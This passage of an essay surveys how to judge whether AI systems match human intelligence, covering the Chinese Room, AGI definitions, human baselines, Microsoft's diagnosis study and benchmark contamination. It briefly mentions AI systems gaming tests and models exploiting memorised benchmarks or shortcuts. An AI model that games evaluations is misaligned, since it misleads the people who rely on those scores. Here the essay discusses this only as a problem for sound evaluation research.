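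Block's more practical worry holds up better. Ordinary people get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them might manage with a modest stock of prepared replies and some tricks like ELIZA's. This is a good reason to distrust a short chat as a test. But such a machine becomes less plausible as the questions get longer and stranger, because each trick covers only the cases its inventor foresaw.

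### A room that answers in Chinese

Block's machine has hardly any program. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle offered an argument meant to cover every program, including very clever ones.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing, and he looks up the shapes in the rulebook to find which shapes to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't know what any of it means, or even that the slips are questions. A computer running the same rules as a program would also only handle symbols by their shape. Searle concluded that if he can follow the whole program without understanding Chinese, then following a program is not enough for understanding.

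The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out six replies to Searle's argument. The most important, the systems reply, is that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, rules and notes. Searle is only one part of that system, as a nerve cell is one part of a brain, and no single nerve cell understands English. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

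His answer works only if he would have to share any understanding that went on in his head. Suppose someone tells him a story and asks him about it, all in Chinese. He gives a shrewd answer about the heroine's motives, but when asked about her in English, he has no idea who she is. It would be natural to say that his brain is now running two systems with separate knowledge, just as a computer can run a chess program without its word processor being able to play chess. The thought experiment shows that the English speaker doesn't understand the Chinese, which everyone had already agreed, but it doesn't show whether the second system does.

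Intuitions about such a room are also hard to trust. By the previous section's estimate, a person running a language model by hand might need 32,000 years for each word. People who find it obvious that there is no understanding in the room are probably imagining a task that one man could do in an afternoon with a large book.

Another reply is that we only know from behaviour that other people understand Chinese, so we should judge the room in the same way. Searle said that this missed the point, because he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. That is fair, but it means his argument doesn't rule out behaviour being excellent evidence of understanding, even if the two are different things.

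Searle also assumes that the room answers perfectly. If a peer is a machine that can do what a person can, the room would be a native speaker's peer at answering questions in Chinese, whatever was going on inside. People care whether a machine understands partly because they want to know how it will handle a question unlike any it has been given. Searle could stipulate that the room answers such questions correctly, but we have to test whether a real machine does.

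### Judging machines the way we judge each other

Chen and colleagues rely on the same comparison with other people. They assume that people have general intelligence, although nobody is right about everything or can do every kind of mental work. We recognise it in others through conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. They argue that it is only fair to judge machines the same way, by whether they show breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strength within them. They think current language models show both.

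Chen and colleagues base their argument on three levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson lists in her description of it for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly the standard of the Turing test. At the second, a system wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and does competent creative and practical work. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. Chen and colleagues put the best models at the second level in February 2026. The Navier–Stokes proof came seven months later and is at least a candidate for the third.

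They are right that perfection is too much to ask, since a standard that every person fails can't be a standard for human-level intelligence. Their point that nobody can do everything is weaker than it looks. Some people can't play the piano and others can't read a balance sheet, but almost every healthy adult can do certain things, and a machine that failed at one of those would lack an ability that people normally share.

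Chen and colleagues answer several objections by asking whether people would meet the same standard. They respond to the objection that models need far more examples than children do by distinguishing ability from the time it took to acquire. On "hallucination", or stating falsehoods with confidence, they point out that people also have false memories and cognitive biases.

Some readers of Daily Nous thought the comparison with false memories was too hasty. Elisa Freschi objected that the models make different kinds of mistakes from people. Another commenter added that philosophy professors can tell you roughly which topics they are weak on, and you could check this against their actual errors, whereas a language model's mistakes come without warning.

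Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe a 2025 study that gives some evidence for this complaint. People and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give a firm verdict even when the researchers had flagged the uncertainty. Those models are older than Astra, so the size of the difference may have changed. It is still the right thing to measure, because a machine can make mistakes and be a peer, but if it couldn't tell when it was likely to be wrong, it would differ in a real way from a competent person.

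Another objection is that language models have no "world model", or internal picture of how things work. The reply in *Nature* is that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. For example, knowing that a glass will probably break if dropped on tiles, but probably not if dropped on a thick carpet, is a small part of a world model.

This is a useful test, especially with situations nobody has written about, but it works less well as a definition. Ali Hasan pointed out on Daily Nous that it conflicts with Searle's argument, which the article doesn't address. Block's machine would also count as having a world model under this definition, since the team would have included sensible replies to questions about glasses and carpets.

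### Does it matter how a machine was made?

Maudlin's main objection was to the idea that fairness requires the same standard for people and machines. A shopper can usually tell real fruit at a glance. But if the shopper learns that some of the fruit on the shelf may be convincing factory-made imitations, a glance is no longer enough, because looking like an apple is now weaker evidence of being one. Similarly, he argued, it is not bias to take into account that engineers built a machine to produce humanlike text.

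Some invented numbers show how much difference this can make. Suppose that 95 in 100 people who reason well can talk fluently about philosophy, but only 1 in 100 people who reason badly can. If you start at even odds on whether a stranger reasons well, hearing them talk fluently about philosophy should make you about 99% sure that they do. Now suppose the speaker is a machine trained on a vast amount of human writing, and that it would talk fluently half the time even if it couldn't reason at all. The same conversation should leave you only about 66% sure.

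So Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence in a machine, but how much weaker depends on the test. Training on human writing makes fluent talk much easier to produce, but it helps far less with correctly proving an unsolved problem. A machine that couldn't reason about mathematics would almost never produce such a proof, so the proof is strong evidence of mathematical ability whoever or whatever wrote it. It is weaker evidence that a machine has the common sense a human mathematician would also have, for the same reason that Deep Blue's skill at chess was no sign that it could plan a holiday.

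When another commenter asked Maudlin whether any results could be good enough to persuade him, he said no and cited the look-up table. His argument doesn't support so strong an answer. The table shows that good output does not guarantee intelligence, but Maudlin had described the judgement as an inference to the best explanation, which doesn't require a guarantee.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to build a system to produce the signs of thought and then count those signs as evidence of thought. He prefers to say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law. He makes an exception for computer code, because code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The exception matters more than he suggests, since it covers any task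 whose results someone can check independently. His caution fits cases such as testimony better, because a model that writes a moving account of a police beating still can't be a witness to one.

*Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* adds that we trust behaviour in animals partly because they share our biology, which machines don't, and that AI systems may be especially good at gaming tests. It treats this objection as strongest against using behaviour alone to show that a machine is conscious. Ability is easier to establish, because a machine that reliably does a task can do it.

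Vannacci (2026) took the point about origins much further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in *Nature* in April. Vannacci argued that we have no explanation of human behaviour that leaves out intelligence, but that we do have one for language models, because we know they work by statistically predicting the next word. On this view, establishing that a machine has general intelligence would require showing behaviour that its known mechanism can't fully explain.

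No machine could pass that test, because a physical system's mechanism accounts for everything it does. People would fail it too if neuroscience were complete. McDermott's reply to those who dismissed Deep Blue's "blind" search also applies here, because explaining how intelligence works doesn't show that it isn't real.

Vannacci also overstates what we know. Developers know the rule by which training adjusts a model's weights, but that doesn't tell them what procedure the finished weights carry out when the model works on a geometry problem. Leon Bergen, one of the *Nature* authors, told Erika Johnson that they lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci anticipates this objection in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer statement in Italian, and replies that our ignorance about human thought doesn't entitle us to plead ignorance about systems we built. That's true,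 but our knowledge of the models still has gaps.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues similarly argue that language models are statistical approximations, and that an approximation to intelligence is not intelligence. But calling the models approximations does not by itself show what they lack. If a statistical method gave the right answer to every new problem that a person could solve, it would be hard to say how it fell short of intelligence.

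Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a better argument about what happens when two systems give the same answers for different reasons. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite medical tests in which AI models kept giving accurate answers after researchers had removed key information from the questions. If a model still names the right disease when the scan is missing, it didn't get the answer from the scan. That shortcut will fail in a hospital when a patient has a rarer disease.

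Changing a question can reveal a difference between a model and a person that the original question hid, so researchers don't need to look inside the model or settle what intelligence is. Both the evidence for the models and the evidence against them come from behaviour. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the steps it uses and what it is physically made of. A machine can solve the same problem as people using different steps and different materials. Different steps matter for judging ability when they lead to different results in some cases, and a fixed set of familiar questions may never include those cases.

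One of their arguments is weaker now than when they made it. Early in 2026 they discounted AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because the proofs mostly recombined known techniques and some of the problems were more neglected than hard. Nobody could call the Navier–Stokes problem neglected. Their remaining point, that success in mathematics doesn't establish reliability everywhere else, still holds even for harder theorems.

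### Bodies and aims

The *Nature* paper also has to address two things that people have and language models lack, a body and aims of their own. To support its charge of bias, mentioned in the previous section, it argues that people would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking lost none of his intelligence when he could communicate only through text and a speech synthesiser.

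Will Conner replied on Daily Nous that Hawking had a body throughout his life, along with projects of his own. He was also 21 when doctors diagnosed his illness, so he had spent two decades walking about and handling things. His case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not whether it could develop without any. Language models are a better test of that, but an imperfect one, because they learned from text written by people with bodies.

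Conner also argued, more carefully, that bodies matter because intelligence involves getting feedback from the world and adapting to it. But a system can do this without arms or legs. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries something else is adapting to feedback, though in a narrow world. If feedback is what counts, critics should ask how varied a machine's interactions with the world are, and a robot body is one way to make them more varied.

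Tan and Jaiswal, in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that AGI requires a body and that a body is the key to demonstrating AGI convincingly. The second claim is easier to defend. There is no agreed test for AGI, so a demonstration has to persuade people, and a machine that can only write cannot demonstrate a good deal of human ability. Pothos and Widdows (2026), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, trace how Western societies came to value written intelligence highly, which may be one reason fluent text impresses us so much. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) grants that language models have by many measures passed Turing's test, sonnets included, but denies that fluency is the whole of intelligence. An elephant that remembers where to find water in a drought, for example, has an ability that a typed test would not measure.

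Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't form independent goals, and that even agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately when asked and otherwise does nothing. They say such an oracle would be intelligent, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence. Conner found this argument too brief. He thinks it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them flexibly.

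Agents can already do part of what Conner asks for. A coding agent told to fix a bug can decide to read the log, then to write a test, then to drop its first theory, and each of these is a small goal that nobody gave it. But it has no project of its own. That need not be a failure of intelligence, since a brilliant person with no ambition is still brilliant. Noticing which problems are worth working on is a skill, however, and a large part of what makes a good scientist or manager, so any comparison of machines with people has to include that skill, even if it leaves out the desire to use it.

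Chen and colleagues start from a definition based on the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They later argue that an entity could be intelligent without a body or aims, which is a different claim. Conner thinks they slide between "intelligence" and "general intelligence" here, and Daniel Story's objection about the disembodied alien, described in the previous section, is much the same. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds another slip, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that the second term traditionally implied adaptability and goal-directed behaviour across many environments, not a strong record on familiar tests.

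The argument in *Nature* does support the narrower conclusion that some current systems have broad and in places deep intelligence, and that neither their lack of a body nor the way they were made is a good enough reason to deny it. That is already far more than most people expected of computers a decade ago. But human minds also guide hands and choose problems, so both belong on any list of human cognitive tasks. A claim that computers match people on almost all of that list needs results from both computers and people on each task.

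## How can a machine's score be compared fairly with a person's?

People differ widely in what they can do, so "human level" has no clear meaning until someone specifies which people. A machine might have to match the median adult, an educated adult, a specialist, the best person alive or a whole institution such as a hospital. Aguilera Briones points out that "better than the average human" is no clearer, because it also leaves out which tasks the people did, what they had access to and how hard they tried.

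### One score, different people

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, for example, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a test of medical diagnosis for Microsoft from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty-one general physicians tried some of the cases without books or the internet. They reached the right diagnosis 20% of the time on average, and the best of them 41% of the time.

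Suppose a machine also scores 41%. That is far above the average physician in the group and equal to the best one. But it is far below the doctors who originally worked out the cases with the help of specialists, laboratories and the actual patients. Those doctors score 100% by definition, because the answer key comes from the published cases. An adult with no medical training would probably score close to zero. One could truthfully call the machine superhuman, human-level or subhuman, depending on which of these people it is compared with.

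The right comparison group depends on what the claim is for. Someone deciding whether a remote clinic with one general physician should use the machine needs to see it compared with general physicians. Someone who says it could replace a teaching hospital's specialists needs to compare it with those specialists.

The choice of tasks can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a machine scores 90% on questions about text and 40% on questions about pictures, while a group of people average 70% and 75% respectively on the same questions. The machine scores higher overall, 80% to 71%, if text makes up 80% of the test (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 for the machine), but the people score higher, 74% to 50%, if pictures make up 80%.

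For reasons like these, Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level intelligence" can't define AGI. Majumdar would score a system only relative to a stated mix of tasks and a stated budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tools. That is a good argument against using the phrase on its own, but once we specify the people, tasks and resources, whether the machine did better is a factual question.

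### Giving both the same test

Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to take a test with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. The time limit should also be the same, since a person with ten seconds per question isn't doing the same task as a machine that can work for an hour.

The number of attempts allowed affects the comparison. If a machine has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one try, and its developers count a problem as solved when any of five independent tries succeeds, it will score about 83%, because the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A person who solved half the problems with one try at each would score much lower than the machine, despite being better at solving problems on the first try.

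The questions also have to be new to whoever answers them. A language model may have read a published test and its answers during training, which researchers call contamination. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases until they had finished designing their system, and most of these had appeared after the models' training data ended. The AI systems tended to do better on these 56 than on the full set, so memory is unlikely to explain their scores. The physicians could have looked up the published cases online, which is partly why the researchers told them not to use search engines.

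A comparison also needs enough people. *AgentClinic*, another test of diagnosis, had a human baseline of only three physicians, who averaged 54% with a margin of 28.5 points either way. Eight of the eleven language models in the comparison fell within that range (25.5% to 82.5%), although the best of the eight scored more than twice as high as the worst. Such a baseline can't be used to tell which of the eight matched a physician.

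A precise average can still mislead if it combines people with very different levels of experience. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compares AI with two groups of physicians. One had four board-certified physicians, and the other had six, ranging from a doctor who had just passed the German licensing exam to a specialist with 15 years' experience. If the AI matched the second group's average, we still would not know which of those six physicians it could stand in for.

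Published baselines often fall short of these conditions. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 of them and concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and models. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that test models with images and found that only 49 gave any human baseline. Of those 49, one stated a time limit and one stated the screen resolution, which can affect whether people can read small print in a photograph.

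Better reporting would take little effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls on developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the people's test and the machine's, and explain why if they have no human baseline.

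### When a score misleads about ability

Testing a person and a machine under identical conditions can still be unfair. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the knowledge or capacity a system has, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A pianist with a broken wrist plays badly but still knows the music. Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction, and that they should allow for superficial constraints that keep either side from showing what it can do.

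An experiment by Nori and colleagues shows that a machine can score lower because of how researchers pose the task. They first gave several language models a plain instruction to question the patient, order tests and reach a diagnosis. They then used a harness that made the same models act out a panel of five doctors. One kept a ranked list of likely diseases, one chose tests, one argued against the leading diagnosis, one watched the cost and one checked for errors. With the same weights, the models' accuracy rose by an average of 11 percentage points.

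One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. With the plain instruction, OpenAI's model o3 fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, it asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right, so its earlier failure wasn't due to missing medical knowledge. But good physicians question their first guess without being told to, and a model that needs the reminder has a weakness, though one more easily fixed than ignorance.

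A machine can also do well on a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. The benchmark SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real bugs reported in open-source software. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the bug report, with no code or list of files, and asked which file contained the fault. The best accuracy was 76% on the benchmark and 53% on projects outside it. The models probably inferred some correct answers, since bug reports often hint at where the fault is, but the 23-point gap suggests that they had partly memorized the benchmark's projects.

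Test designers can create shortcuts by accident. In Microsoft's pilot studies, physicians and models often asked for medical test results that the published case did not include. The simulation returned "Not Available", which revealed which lines of inquiry the original doctors had not followed. The researchers changed the simulation to generate a plausible result.

### Why an exam can mean less for a machine

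Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. It depends on the test-taker as well as the questions, which is why skill at chess revealed more about people than about Deep Blue. A language model could get every question right on the written theory test that many countries require of learner drivers, without being able to drive. The test is useful for people because they can already see, steer and notice a child near the kerb, so examiners can concentrate on road signs and stopping distances.

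Even if scores on a medical licensing exam predict how well people practice medicine, they may not predict how well language models do. People who know more medicine have usually also spent more time with patients, and language models haven't. To find out whether a high score predicts good medical work by machines, researchers would have to measure both in a range of machines.

Multiple-choice exams also give the relevant facts in one organized paragraph. Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, says AI systems now get everything right on such exams, but that "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Nori and colleagues point out that this format can hide serious faults, such as ordering tests indiscriminately or sticking with an early guess, so they built a test in which the doctor or machine has to ask for the facts.

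### Microsoft's diagnosis study

*Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a language model in the panel-of-doctors harness, on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports results on the journal's very hard cases and on a separate set of more typical emergency cases.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the journal | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
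| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

In the test described in the 2025 paper, each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or machine can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file answers the questions and supplies the test results. Another language model marks the diagnosis and accepts it if any error would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged.

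These stand-ins for patient and examiner seem to have worked well. Physicians reviewed 508 of the simulated replies and flagged eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis. They also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the automatic grader on five, usually because they thought it was too strict. Errors in the simulation are therefore unlikely to explain the 47-point gap.

The physicians are a more likely source of doubt. All 21 in the 2025 paper were generalists from the United States or Britain with a median of 12 years' experience, and 17 worked in primary care. They typed their questions into a chat window, which is normal for using a language model but unusual in medical practice. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as they could, and they spent about 12 minutes on each. Some might have done better with fewer cases and more time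 on each.

Access to references made a large difference to physicians' scores. General physicians in the *Science* comparison could use textbooks and the internet, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). They scored 36%, compared with 22% for physicians without help, and their working conditions were much closer to ordinary practice. The machine's score on the very hard cases is a little over twice the 36%, but nearly four times the 22%.

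The results support the narrow claim that MAI-DxO is better than individual general physicians at diagnosing a simulated patient through typed questions and test results. The comparison did not include specialists working as a team, and the researchers did not measure treatment or patients' health. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the fair comparison is with one physician or with a hospital-like team. A generalist who suspects cancer normally refers the patient to an oncologist, so a generalist's job does not require naming a rare tumour unaided.

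The emergency cases are better evidence about everyday medicine than the very hard cases. Physicians did better on the emergency cases, while the machine scored about the same on both, so its lead fell from 47 points to 33. The lead might be smaller still for the colds and sore backs that family doctors often see, but the study doesn't show whether it would be.

None of the journal's cases involved a healthy patient, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses disease in healthy people. That error rate matters a great deal when most people are well. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 people who visit a clinic have a serious disease. A system that caught 83% of those cases but wrongly diagnosed the disease in 10% of the others would flag about 8 people who had it and 99 who didn't.

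Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. That should better show how it performs on cases that were not chosen for being interesting.

### Testing the model or the whole system

MAI-DxO's score reflects both a model and a harness. In the 2025 figures, o3 with the plain instruction got 78.6% of the cases right at a cost of $7,850 per case. The panel raised its accuracy to 81.9% and lowered the cost to $4,735. Combining the answers of several panels on each case raised accuracy to 85.5%, at $7,184. Most of o3's lead over the physicians therefore came from the model, and the harness mainly saved money, although it improved the accuracy of weaker models more. The harness can matter far more on other tests, as Astra's two very different scores on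 ARC Prize's games show.

Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system because it is difficult to take apart and because results for the bare model are less and less informative about how the system performs in use. They point out that the human brain also has specialised, interconnected parts.

This approach makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness. They concede that tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory. They say people in the comparison should at least have the same tools. That makes the contest fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory. A researcher who wants to compare memory has to take the search engine away from both sides, whereas someone choosing a system for a library's enquiry desk should leave it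 on.

Another danger is that engineers will build a harness around one benchmark, much as IBM built Deep Blue around chess. Some of the score then reflects what the engineers worked out themselves and wrote into the software. Nori and colleagues guarded against this by settling their methods before they ran anything on the 56 newest cases. Developers who say that a whole system matches people could likewise finalize the harness before they see the tasks.

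## How could one tell that the whole range of human abilities has been matched?

Microsoft's study compared a machine with physicians at one job, diagnosis. Anyone who claims that a machine matches people in every mental ability needs a similar comparison for each of the others. They also have to decide which abilities to include, how well the machine must do on each, and whether excelling at some makes up for failing at others. Researchers have made several detailed proposals since 2023, and they disagree on all three points.

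### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a grid for classifying AI systems. Its rows rank a system's performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a translation program is compared only with people who speak both languages. Its columns separate systems that perform at that level in one area from those that do so over a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

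| Level | Performance | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
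| Superhuman | Better than everyone | The chess program Stockfish | None |

The grid made it easy to explain how Deep Blue could be far better than ChatGPT at chess and still be further from AGI. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that frontier language models were then rated Emerging, and that no deployed system was rated a Competent AGI. Those ratings are now of historical interest, since the models they covered could not have proved an important new theorem.

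A system had to perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks to reach that level in the general column, but Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks. A system that equals the median skilled adult on 60 tasks out of 100 and is hopeless at the other 40 would be a Competent AGI, because it does most of them. The same system could fail on a different list with more of the kinds of task it can't do. Later proposals tried to take the list from psychology, so that it would not depend on what AI researchers happened to think of.

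### Ten abilities from human intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and his 30 or so co-authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the sceptic Gary Marcus. The paper's list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over decades from the results of mental tests.

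The method behind the theory is factor analysis. Researchers give many people many tests and calculate the correlation between scores on each pair of tests, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means that one exactly predicts the other. Suppose that vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at 0.7, that mental rotation and jigsaw puzzles also correlate at 0.7, and that each verbal test correlates with each spatial one at only 0.3. The simplest explanation is that the four tests draw on two broad abilities, one verbal and one spatial. The positive correlation between the two kinds of test means that people who do well on one kind also tend to do better than average on the other. Psychologists attribute this to a general factor, called *g*.

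In a 1993 book, John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of such results and arrived at three layers, with *g* at the top, a handful of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Psychologists later merged his scheme with an older one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. Most major one-on-one intelligence tests now follow the combined theory, at least loosely.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares Hendrycks's list with 16 broad abilities from a version of the theory by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, another of Hendrycks's co-authors. Hendrycks's list leaves out smell, touch, the sense of bodily movement and physical dexterity. It also splits long-term memory, a single ability in McGrew's list, into storing new things and retrieving old ones. It has ten domains, each worth 10 points.

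| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 or 5 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 or 58 |

GPT-5 has two totals because the paper gives it 5 points for working memory in the summary and 4 in the detailed breakdown. People quote both totals, but the difference doesn't affect any conclusion.

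The subtotals are more informative. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction and planning but only half marks for induction, which means working out a rule from examples. In the auditory domain, it got all 4 points for transcribing speech and none for rhythm or musical judgement. It got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations. It also got no points in any category of memory storage, which includes simple tasks such as recalling an address from earlier in the day or how a user's draft novel ended.

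The total doubled between the two models, which were released a little over two years apart. Most of the rise came from reasoning, mathematics, and the ability to process pictures and sound, which GPT-4 lacked entirely in this assessment. As of August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the scores still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model* still used the same numbers in November. Nobody seems to have tested Astra on the full set, so the 57% score is for a system more than a year out of date.

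### How far to trust the 57%

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system by hand, using the best material available at the time, and decide whether it can do each task. This protects the score against companies that train their models on a published test, but two careful graders may arrive at different totals.

A model's score can depend on which version of a task it is given. The reasoning domain includes 1 point for "adaptation", with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test as the example. In this test, a person must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and hears only whether each choice was right. After a run of right answers, the rule changes without warning. GPT-5 scored 0 for adaptation, but it evidently had some of this ability. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive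 Abilities* (2026), it worked out all six rules in the easy version of the test and needed only six cards to complete the first, while weaker models kept sorting by a rule that no longer applied.

A similar problem affects whole domains. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) adapted parts of the WAIS-IV, a standard adult intelligence test, for a range of models. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile of people on working memory, and below the 1st percentile on perceptual reasoning, which involves pictures and patterns. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 at most half marks for working memory. The two results are compatible because the tests differ. The WAIS-IV tests working memory with spoken numbers and sums, which are easy to turn into text, while Hendrycks and colleagues give only 2 of their 10 points for working memory to text and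 the rest to sounds, images and combinations of them. A reader who saw only the label "working memory" would conclude that one of the studies was wrong.

The pass mark is also higher than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the value of *k* for which the integral of *kxe*⁻²ˣ from zero to infinity equals 1. Many history graduates could answer neither. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, and that having a college degree is not enough. That target is defensible, but they did not give the whole set to a sample of people, so nobody knows what an ordinary graduate would score. If it were 80%, GPT-5's 57% would be 23 points below an ordinary graduate, rather than 43.

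Aguilera Briones notes that psychologists developed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory long before anyone could use it to judge a language model, which is a reason to trust its list of abilities more than one written for that purpose. But people with views about AI later chose the tasks, the equal weights and the 100% pass mark, so those choices need a separate defence.

The weights can change the result a lot. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half of its generality score to sensing and moving, and divides the other half equally between quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. GPT-5 would score about 39% with these weights if it were given Hendrycks's figures for the nearest domains (100, 70, 40 and 100) and zero for controlling a body.

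### Do human abilities divide up machines correctly?

Factor analysis finds the ways in which people differ. It can't find an ability that every healthy adult has to about the same degree, because scores that don't vary don't correlate with anything. This limitation matters much more when psychologists compare people with machines than when they compare people with one another, because a machine might lack those abilities.

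Object permanence, the knowledge that things continue to exist when they are out of sight, is an example. Infants acquire it, and adults don't differ in it enough to give it a place among the broad abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the strengths of several AI systems on eight dimensions, including object permanence. It was among the weakest, along with planning actions, while factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest. Hendrycks and colleagues did add some tasks that go beyond the usual intelligence test, such as judging whether what happens in a short video is physically possible, but they had to think of these themselves.

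Abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 language models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with human data. When they grouped the tasks by the mental ability each is supposed to involve, the groups did not reliably predict a model's performance better than random groups of the same size. Anyone can download the weights of the models tested, so the best commercial models may differ. But if the finding holds more widely, a good score on two or three reasoning tasks is weaker evidence of a machine's other reasoning abilities than it would be of a person's.

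The same study gives an example of a superficial similarity between language models and people that can mislead. In an n-back task, people watch a series of letters and respond when one matches the letter a fixed number of steps earlier. They are more likely to respond wrongly to a "lure", a letter that appeared recently but at the wrong distance. Language models show the same effect, but they also respond far more often than people do to ordinary letters that match nothing. The lure effect therefore doesn't by itself show that they keep track of letters as people do.

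A list of human abilities is still a reasonable place to start, because testing whether a machine can do what people can do requires covering those abilities. But since a machine's own abilities may divide up differently, testers need to give it more tasks for each ability than they would give a person, including tasks too easy to be worth giving an adult.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with ordinary adults

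In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues criticized earlier efforts, including Hendrycks's, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Their own list draws on brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind as well as testing. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

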